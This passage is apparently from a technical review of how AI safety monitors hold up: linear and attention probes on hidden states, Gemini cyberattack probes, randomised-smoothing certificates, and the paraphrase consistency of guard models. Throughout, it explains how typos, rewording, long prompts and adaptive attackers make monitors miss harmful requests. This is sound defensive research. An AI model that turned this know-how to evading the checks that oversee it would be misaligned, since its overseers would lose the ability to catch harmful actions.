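Adding Gaussian noise directly to the hidden state is the perturbation that takes the least compute, because the language model doesn't have to process any new text. If the noise is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation *σ*, the score of a probe with weight vector *w* has variance *σ*²‖*w*‖². With *w* = (3, 4) and *σ* = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so the score typically moves by about 0.5.

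Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what this does to training. In linear regression, the loss for one example is half the squared error. Noise with an average of zero leaves the average error unchanged but adds half the variance to the loss. Over *n* examples, training on noisy copies therefore gives the same result as training on clean ones with an added penalty of

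½ *n* *σ*²‖*w*‖²

Most probes use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. For these, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty:

½ *σ*²‖*w*‖² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to example *i*. The factor *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is 0.25 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p*ᵢ is 0.01 or 0.99, so the penalty favours small weights and confident predictions. The approximation is usually close, but it is somewhat too high when *p*ᵢ is near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

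Both penalties depend on the length of *w* and contain no information about typos. Two weight vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how far a typo moves their scores. Adversarial training with a distance limit *ε* has the same limitation, because the worst shift changes a score by *ε*‖*w*‖, as calculated earlier.

To see what realistic errors add, suppose a hidden state has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among messages of the same class. Malicious and benign messages differ by 4 on average in the first feature and by 2 in the second. Typos add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the first feature but don't affect the second. The best linear probe weights each feature in proportion to its average difference between classes divided by its variance within a class.

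| Training data | Ratio of weights | Gap on clean messages | Gap on messages with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 : 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise in both features | 2 : 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Realistic typos | 1 : 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Each gap is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations. Gaussian noise increases the variance of both features equally, so it shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. Training on typos moves most of the weight to the second feature, which makes the probe more robust but less accurate on clean messages. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a probe may find directions that separate the classes well and barely respond to typos, and then the loss of accuracy can be small. If the features had unequal variances to begin with, Gaussian noise would also change the direction of the weight vector, but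 for reasons unrelated to typos.

### Training on realistic errors

David and colleagues edited the text of the training messages and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B again, so the probe learned from hidden states that real typing errors produce. They used four families of edits near the end of the message: a typo in the last word, an added or missing final full stop, a stray capital, and wrong final punctuation. Each family altered a given training message with probability 0.5, and every message got at least one edit, for an average of about two. The test used the same fixed combination of errors that had exposed the weakness.

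At a 1% false positive rate, the retrained probe caught 93.8% of malicious messages with typing errors, up from 85.4%. This recovered about 70% of the 12 points lost to the errors. The probe also caught 97.5% of correctly typed malicious messages, compared with 97.4% before, even though every message in its training had contained an edit.

Because training used random combinations of errors, the probe could not memorise the combination in the test. But four of the five errors in that combination were of kinds the probe had trained on, and the fifth, a typo a few words earlier, disturbs the readout less. The result is therefore better evidence of how the probe handles new mixtures of familiar errors than of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

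Other work suggests that the difference matters. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, studied not monitors but embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. They trained two copies of one model. In one copy's training data, they replaced half of the matched sentence pairs with pairs made up of a clean sentence and a version of it with random wrong characters. With a tenth of all characters corrupted, that copy kept 59% of its performance on clean text, compared with 52% for the other. The training did not help against missing words. Training on a mixture of wrong characters, missing words and keyboard typos helped just as much against wrong characters, and the model also stayed robust to missing words.

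Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to how models split text into tokens. One wrong character can break a word into several unrelated pieces, changing about three tokens, while a missing word changes between one and two. So a developer who adds typos to a probe's training data can't assume that the probe will work on text with missing words.

Even familiar errors still cost the retrained probe something. David and colleagues tested it on one edit at a time:

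| Edit | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| None | 97.5% |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 98.0% |
| Question mark replaced by an unusual character | 96.6% |
| Typo in the last word | 95.7% |
| Final full stop added or removed | 95.5% |
| Stray capital | 95.5% |
| Full stop replaced by an unusual character | 93.8% |
| Fixed combination of five errors | 93.8% |

Replacing one full stop lowers the catch rate as much as the whole combination does. Fewer than one in five training messages had this edit, so more examples of it might help. But the typo in the last word appeared in about half of the training messages and still lowered the catch rate by nearly 2 points. Some errors may damage the hidden state at that position so much that no linear probe there can make up for it.

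### Reading the state after a fixed suffix

The effect of a typo fades over the following tokens, so David and colleagues also tried reading the hidden state further from the message. They appended about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text to the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of that text. They then retrained the same kind of linear probe at the new position, using only correctly typed messages.

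The suffix doesn't alter the model's reply. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The monitor has the model process the suffix after the cached message, reads the state, and then discards the suffix's part of the cache before the model writes its reply.

| Linear probe | Correctly typed | With errors near the end | Loss |
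|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on edited messages | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Read after a suffix | 99.3% | 98.65% | 0.6 points |

With the suffix, the probe catches more malicious messages when they contain errors than the original probe does when they don't. Augmenting the training data requires a developer to guess which errors people will make. The suffix avoids this because it relies on distance from the error, which weakens the effects of typos and wrong punctuation marks in much the same way.

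Distance explains only part of the effect. In a separate test on 100 ordinary prompts, David and colleagues put the same suffix either inside the user's message or in a separate block marked as coming from the system. At equal distance, the separate block roughly halved the remaining rotation, cutting it by about 9 degrees in the last layer, which implies that about 9 degrees were left. Without any suffix, a typo ten tokens from the readout had caused a rotation of only 4.7 degrees, so a small rotation alone can't explain the probe's small loss. The retrained probe may rely on directions that typing errors hardly affect. The suffix tokens can also draw on every part of the message, which may make the state at the end a better summary of it. That would fit the improvement on correctly typed messages.

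Unlike augmentation, the suffix also adds processing time and memory use when the monitor runs. On an A100 graphics processor, processing the extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds when the model handled one message at a time. With 32 messages at once, it added 71 milliseconds (about 35%) to a batch of short messages that otherwise took 201, and 135 milliseconds (about 3%) to a batch of long ones that otherwise took 4,152. The extra cache takes up 3.75 megabytes per message, whatever the message's length.

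These results concern errors near the end of a message. If every second word contains a typo, the suffix still separates the readout from the nearest error, but the readout draws on damaged words. David and colleagues published no figures for the suffix under that heavier noise, and they didn't test either repair against an adaptive attacker. They suggest combining the repairs, for example by training a many-token probe on edited messages and placing it behind a suffix, but leave this for future work.

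For models that reason before they answer, the researchers suggest placing the suffix in the chain of thought, which normally follows the user's message. They didn't test a probe there. Such a probe would still read a state that reflects the user's message more than a plan, because the model would not yet have written any reasoning of its own.

### Datasets missing from training

Both repairs worked on messages from datasets used to train the probe. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, every type of probe did much worse, even on correctly typed messages. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the linear probe on datasets used in training.

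| Probe | AUC within datasets | AUC across datasets | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.81 | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 80.0% |
| Averaging network | 0.84 | 0.75 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.92 | 0.81 | 81.0% |
| Maximum pooling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 82.1% |

The first AUC column is an average over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign messages, with each dataset ranked separately. The second is the AUC when the messages from all seven are ranked together. It is lower for every probe because scores from different datasets aren't comparable. A benign message in one dataset may score 0.8 while a malicious message in another scores 0.6, even if the probe ranks the messages within each dataset perfectly. No single threshold would then separate malicious from benign messages in both datasets. The attention probe has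 the highest AUC within datasets, but across them its AUC is lower than that of maximum pooling and the 16-token average.

The linear and maximum-pooling probes fail in opposite ways on text that involves tools. On a dataset of attacks planted in tool output, the linear probe caught every attack and the maximum-pooling probe caught 6.6%. On a dataset of harmless tool use, the linear probe wrongly flagged 93% of cases and the maximum-pooling probe flagged 0.1%. This pattern fits the researchers' view that the probes rely partly on surface features. It does not hold on every dataset, however, since both probes flagged nearly all of the harmless tool conversations mentioned earlier.

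Noise-augmented training is unlikely to fix this, because it averages over altered copies of the training messages, and adding typos doesn't turn a short question into a long exchange with a tool. David and colleagues expect augmentation to recover less of the loss on unfamiliar datasets, but they didn't measure it. They did test the suffix on those datasets, where it raised the share of correctly typed malicious messages caught at 1% FPR from 38.9% to 47.2%. The loss from typing errors grew slightly, from 3.5 to 4.5 points. The probe with the suffix still caught more malicious messages with errors than the original probe caught without them, although it missed over half.

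*When Benchmarks Lie* used the same kind of test and found that representing the hidden state differently didn't help. Probes that read the raw states reached an AUC of 0.912, while those that read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a small number of active features, reached 0.838.

Some changes keep the topic the same but alter the text far more than typing errors do. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes that look for deception in a model's hidden states. The researchers trained the probes without augmentation, then had the models write in eight styles, such as a pirate's. The average AUC was 0.65 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.76 for one with 4 billion. For a model with 27 billion, the probe did no better than chance in any style. The researchers attribute this to the largest model following style instructions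 so thoroughly that the style overwrites the features the probe had learned. The typing-error probes came from a model with 8 billion parameters, so their robustness may not carry over to larger models.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested something closer to a monitor of plans. They trained probes to predict from an agent's hidden states whether its tool actions were correct, using only runs without an attack. In an adversarial test that the researchers call system override, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty did better than the probe. One was the average log probability the model had assigned to the words of its tool call. The comparison covers one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

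### Google's probes for Gemini

The most detailed account of distribution shift in probes meant for a real product comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in January 2026 described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the hidden states that a user's prompt produces in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so like the typing-error probes, they classify the request. The task is hard because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

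The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 short examples and conversations, only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns. They tested the probes on nine datasets that all differed from the training data. The biggest difference was length. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories and ran to about 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed at the start, at the end or between repositories. In another dataset, a language model had disguised harmful requests as part of a story.

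For comparison, the researchers prompted Gemini models to judge the text directly. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed in four of the tests and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Disguised attacks | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
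| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averages over all tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens is only 1/18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Maximum pooling avoids this dilution, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer prompts. If each token had a one in ten million chance of producing a stray high score, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would almost never set off the alarm, but a harmless 900,000-token prompt would set it off about 9% of the time. One maximum-pooling probe in the study flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts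 and 7.8% of harmless long ones.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways to handle long prompts. The first was to train on them directly, which cut the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. The second was to use a rolling attention probe, which computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of attacks in long ones. Here a better readout largely made up for the missing training data, much as the suffix did for typing errors.

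No such repair worked for the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and over two-fifths of the disguised ones. The prompted language models did better on these but were also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than twice as many disguised attacks as plain short ones, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 11% of those in short prompts. However, on a collection of published techniques for getting past safeguards, the rolling probe missed only 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%.

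The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation data rather than fixing a common false-alarm rate. They used a score that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting suits a product whose users are nearly all harmless, but it can hide a high rate of missed attacks. The attention probe that missed 88% of attacks in long prompts had an overall weighted error of only 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

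Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. They used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and passed the cases in between to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The language model can only correct the probe's mistakes on the prompts it receives, so an unfamiliar kind of attack that gets a very low probe score would still be missed.

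The researchers conclude that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers, and that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They tested probes only on inputs and call probing the model's own output an important next step. They also didn't test whether a probe could flag a response partway through, which a monitor would have to do to stop an agent before it acts on its plan.

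## What can be proved by voting over noisy copies

Noise-augmented training lowers a monitor's average loss but does not guarantee anything about the worst change an adaptive attacker could find. Such a guarantee requires a certified radius, a distance within which provably no change to the input can alter the verdict. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers of any size. A program makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the majority verdict.

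### From a majority to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the guarantee extends when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and let *p* be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the majority verdict. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* in each coordinate, no shift of the input shorter than

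*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share *p* of the curve lies. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so an even split gives no guarantee, while Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the classifier whose majority share falls most under a given shift, which is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With *σ* = 0.5 and a share of 93.3%, that boundary lies 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.75, from the input. A shift of 0.5 towards it lowers the majority share to 69%, and a shift of 0.75 lowers it to 50%. Any other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the same shift. The radius therefore holds for every network, and nobody could prove a larger one from *p* alone.

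The theorem also applies to wrong verdicts. If the monitor labels nearly all noisy copies of a harmful message harmless, the theorem guarantees only that changes within the radius won't correct the mistake.

### What a larger radius costs

A developer can't classify every noisy copy, so they have to estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose all 100 copies in a sample agree. If *p* were below 0.933, that would happen less than once in 1,000 samples, because 0.933¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001. The developer can therefore be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.933. The table shows the best case at *σ* = 0.5, where all copies agree.

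| Copies | Lowest plausible share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

A thousand times as many runs makes the radius only about 2.5 times as large. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 100,000 noisy copies per image.

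Voting without calculating a radius needs far fewer copies, and 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. But some votes are then too close to call, and the method abstains. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make the method abstain by pushing an input towards a tie. A monitor would probably have to treat an abstention as an alarm, which would increase false alarms.

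More noise also increases the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images, but accuracy still fell as the noise increased.

| Noise level | Accuracy without a guarantee | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
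| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 1 covers a change to each of 100 pixels of 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. It doesn't cover the attack that halved the robot arm's success, which could change every brightness value by 8 steps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so the total length of that change could reach 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.

### The exact margin of a linear probe

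A linear probe gains nothing from voting. Adding noise to the hidden state it reads changes the score by a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative. More than half of the noisy scores therefore fall on the same side of the threshold as the original score, so the majority verdict always matches the original.

The probe doesn't need the vote to get a guarantee either. With the threshold absorbed into the constant *b*, the distance from a hidden state *x* to the boundary between the two verdicts is

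|*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

No shift shorter than the margin can change the verdict, and a slightly longer one in the right direction always does. For *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *x* = (1, 1), the score is 2 and the margin is 2/5 = 0.4. If *σ* is 0.5, about Φ(0.4/0.5) ≈ 79% of noisy copies get the original verdict, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem then gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals the margin. When the share is estimated by sampling, a cautious estimate gives a radius smaller than the true margin.

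For nonlinear probes, such as the attention and maximum-pooling designs, voting can change verdicts and provide a radius that would otherwise be hard to calculate. The language model needs to run only once, because the program adds noise to the stored hidden states and reruns only the small probe. But the guarantee applies to changes in the hidden states, while people and attackers change the text.

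### How far a typo moves a hidden state

The angles that David and colleagues measured allow a comparison between typing errors and a certified radius. Neither they nor Cohen and colleagues made this comparison, so the following is a rough calculation from their published figures.

Rotating a vector of length *L* by an angle *θ* moves its tip by 2*L* sin(*θ*/2). A typo rotated the hidden state at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. If the state had an illustrative length of 100, its tip would move 73 to 94 units, far more than the certified radii of 0.75 to 1.91 in the example above. Even at a readout position ten tokens after the typo, where the rotation was only 4.7 degrees, it would move about 8 units.

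Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. To certify a radius of 73 with 1,000 agreeing copies, the noise level would have to be about 30. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a noise vector at that level is typically 30 × 64 ≈ 1,900 long, or 19 times the length of the state.

Under any certification method, a harmful message and a harmless one that get different verdicts can't have overlapping certified regions, so their two radii can't add up to more than the distance between them. The final hidden states of two different messages were 34.6 degrees apart on average, or about 59 units. If harmful and harmless messages are typically that far apart, the two radii average at most about 30 units. Replacing a final question mark with an unusual character moved the state about 46 units, so at that distance the probe can't have a guarantee that covers this edit for both messages.

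This argument also holds for lengths other than 100, because rescaling the states changes the margins in proportion. The exact distances would differ for David and colleagues' own probe, since they standardised each coordinate before training it.

Typing errors left the median malicious message's score unchanged, so a probe can work without a guarantee. A certified radius has to cover shifts in every direction, including many that no edit to the text could produce, so it is too small to cover an ordinary typo. A guarantee for text should be measured in edits instead.

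### Voting over edited text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers therefore create noisy copies by deleting, masking or replacing parts of the text.

The guarantee is easiest to follow for masking. Suppose a program hides each token with probability *β*, and an attacker has changed *d* tokens. With probability *β*ᵈ, a copy hides all the changed tokens, and the original and altered texts then look identical. In the worst case, every other copy changes its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show that a starting share of *p* therefore falls no lower than

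*p* − (1 − *β*ᵈ)

If *p* is 99% and the verdict needs a simple majority, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of tokens hidden | Changed tokens covered |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |

For the proof to cover six changed tokens, the monitor has to reach nearly the same verdict every time with nine-tenths of the text hidden. That may be possible for a long email about one subject, but a 20-token request would have only two tokens visible on average. *CluCERT* (2025) uses gentler noise, replacing the masked words with others of similar meaning so that the copies remain plausible text.

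Masking keeps the number of tokens the same, so its guarantee covers only substitutions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also covers insertions and deletions by removing random tokens from each copy. If an attacker inserts a word, the copies that lose it could also have come from the original text, and the guarantee relies on this overlap. The method deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, which can usually spare more.

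Huang and colleagues tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news. They took a vote among 1,000 copies to reach a verdict and used 4,000 to certify it. The method's accuracy on unaltered text was 0 to 2 percentage points lower than that of two earlier smoothing methods, and its average certified radius was over 50% larger. Because all three methods use smoothing, this comparison doesn't show how much smoothing itself reduces accuracy.

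The median number of altered texts covered by the guarantee also reportedly rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens, that corresponds to only four or five substitutions, because with 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about 10 million ways to substitute a single token.

Chen and colleagues certified a language model prompted to detect harmful requests, which is closer to a safety monitor. They made the copies by replacing tokens with random ones. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. With Llama-3-8B, it was 6.41, but only for substitutions within a fixed region after the request.

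These radii are too small for many realistic changes, since rewording a sentence can easily replace more than two tokens. Much larger radii would force a detector to give some wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the detector would still have to label harmful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a substitute for measuring changes in meaning.

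A certified radius also needs a false-positive rate beside it, since a detector that flags everything has an unlimited radius.

Some guarantees depend on estimates of how often attacks succeed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt to disrupt text an attacker has added. Its certificate assumes that once at least *k* characters of the added text have changed, the attack succeeds at most a fraction *ε* of the time. Developers estimate *ε* from known attacks. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every possible edit, because an adaptive attacker could look for text that survives such changes more often.

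### From requests to plans

Chen and colleagues' formula could in principle apply to a chain of thought, with a judge that labels the model's output safe or unsafe. They mention reasoning as a possible target but expect practical certification to be difficult, and they certify only the detector of harmful requests. *SMSR* (2026) comes closer to agents by adapting the masking argument to an agent's stored memory, from which the agent retrieves entries to answer a new request. The guarantee assumes an attacker controls only a limited number of entries. It covers an input to the agent's plans, but not a monitor's verdict on them.

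Voting could work for a monitor that reads a finished plan if the only threat is someone altering the text before the monitor receives it. The program would make each copy by deleting or masking parts of the plan, so the agent wouldn't have to run again, but the monitor would have to read every copy. In David and colleagues' tests, a batch of 32 short messages took about 0.2 seconds, so 1,000 copies of one message would take about 6 seconds on the same hardware. A long chain of thought would take much longer.

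The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the agent's own input. Altering one word of that input can lead the agent to write a different chain of thought, which may differ by hundreds of tokens, far more than a radius of two or six allows. A developer could instead run the agent on 1,000 noisy copies of its input and have the monitor judge each resulting plan. But the majority verdict would apply to the plans the agent usually makes in such situations, and the plan it is about to carry out could be one of the few dangerous exceptions.

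## Guard models and reworded text

Rewording a sentence can replace most of its tokens, while a voting guarantee covers only a handful. Researchers can instead reword many texts and count how often the verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* for guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They then trained the guards to give similar scores to different wordings of the same text.

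These guards read a chatbot's replies, not an agent's plans. They also receive the user's message but are instructed to judge only the reply.

### Making and checking the paraphrases

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on hate speech. The same model then reworded each reply and judged which versions had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos discarded the rest.

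The paper tests this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as the same meaning, the judge's precision is only 64%, meaning that 64% of the pairs it accepted were true paraphrases. The paper also reports a precision of over 90%, but the judge reaches that only with a looser definition of similarity or by rejecting more than nine in ten true paraphrases.

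The 64% probably understates how well the filter worked in the study, because only a quarter of the test pairs had the same meaning. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases were faithful, then at the same error rates, about 4% of those that passed the filter would be unfaithful. But even 4% matters when a single changed verdict counts against the guard, because with ten paraphrases per reply, about a third of the replies would have at least one unfaithful paraphrase.

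In one of the paper's examples, the safety score from Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model made by Meta, rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" was reworded as "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different score may be reasonable. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026), which describes training a different kind of classifier on paraphrases, warns that changing a name, quantity, time or negation can change the correct label.

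Pinneri and Louizos avoided this problem in a smaller test with paraphrases that people wrote and checked. One set contained different ways of refusing to answer. A refusal is harmless whatever the user asked, so an "unsafe" verdict on one is clearly wrong. In the paper's opening example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score of at least 0.95 across user prompts, but most refusals scored more than 0.7 away from the original refusal after at least one prompt.

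### Flips by confidence band

Each guard gives a reply a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original replies into three bands: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). They counted an original reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5.

This way of counting gives higher rates than the share of individual verdicts that change. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer. The first method counts the question as 100% flipped, and the second counts it as 25%.

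| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change can move a score of 0.45 past 0.5. Flips in the unsafe band are more worrying, because they mean the guard would have confidently blocked a reply in one wording but let it through in another. Someone trying to get harmful text past the guard needs only one such wording. Developers who send only middling scores for a second opinion, as in the combined system that Kramár and colleagues tested, would also miss any paraphrase that scored confidently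 safe. The flip rate doesn't show how many paraphrases did so, because it treats a score of 0.55 the same as 0.95.

The rates in the unsafe band probably come from few replies. The paper doesn't give the size of each band, but 5 flips among 14 replies would produce the 35.71%, and 17 among 32 would produce the 53.12%, though larger counts could give the same percentages. If the count was 5 in 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%, so the table is weak evidence of which guard is best. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 replies in the safe band.

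This imbalance can also produce a high flip rate in a guard that never misses anything harmful. Suppose there are 2,000 replies, 10 of them harmful, and each has one paraphrase. The guard flags the harmful ones in any wording, but also flags 0.5% of harmless texts more or less at random. It therefore flags about 20 originals, 10 harmful and 10 harmless. Nearly all the paraphrases of those 10 harmless originals score safe, so the flip rate is about 50% among flagged originals and 0.5% among the others. These rates resemble those in the published table, even though every flip from unsafe to safe in this example corrects a false alarm.

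Whether this happened in the study depends on how many of the flagged replies were really harmful. Human labels for a few dozen replies would have shown that.

### Training on agreement

Noise-augmented training alters an example's text but keeps its label. Pinneri and Louizos had no labels for their replies, so they used the guard's own scores to set a target for each group of paraphrases.

The guard first scores every paraphrase, and the researchers select groups for training partly by how much these scores vary. They convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. They use the quartiles to calculate whether the scores have a longer tail on one side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and about the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. The researchers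 call this a skew-aware conservative target and compare it with the mean and the median.

| Scores of five paraphrases | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The loss is the average distance between the scores *p*ᵢ and the target *p̂*:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

For the first row of the table, the loss is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.75)/5 = 0.26. Training lowers it by moving the scores towards the target of 0.15, mainly the two high ones. The researchers adjust only a small set of added weights and recalculate the target for each batch as the guard changes. This training needs no human labelling, although the guard's original training did use labels.

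The term "conservative" fits the first row better than the second. In the second row, the target of 0.85 is higher than both the mean and the median, so the guard learns to rate all five versions as safer than its previous average rating.

### What the training changed

According to the paper, training reduced the average flip rate across the three bands by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. The average weights each band equally, and most of the drop came from the small unsafe band, where the rate fell from 52% to 8%.

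A band's flip rate can also fall without any verdict changing. The paper shows this with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides every score's log-odds by a constant to make a model less confident. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39. The verdict is still "unsafe", but the reply moves from the unsafe band to the ambiguous one. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the unsafe band from 53% to 0% without changing any verdict.

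Dividing the originals only at 0.5 avoids this problem. The paper's appendix reports those rates, which show a smaller benefit:

| Guard model | Flips, original rated unsafe | Flips, original rated safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
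| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, all six guards changed their ratings from unsafe to safe less often, which is the most important improvement for a monitor. But for each guard, at least a third of the replies it rated unsafe still had a paraphrase that it rated safe.

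After training, flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six guards. Because the guards rated most replies safe, these added flips may outnumber the unsafe-to-safe flips that training prevented. Suppose Llama Guard 1B rated 40 of 2,000 originals unsafe both before and after training. The published rates would then give about 57 flipped originals before training (32 from unsafe to safe and 25 from safe to unsafe) and 72 after (15 and 57), so the guard would have become less consistent overall. A developer might still accept that exchange, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed harmful reply.

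BeaverTails is a set of replies that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Five of the six guards became more accurate on it, and average accuracy across all six rose by 1.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of about 2.5% is the relative increase.

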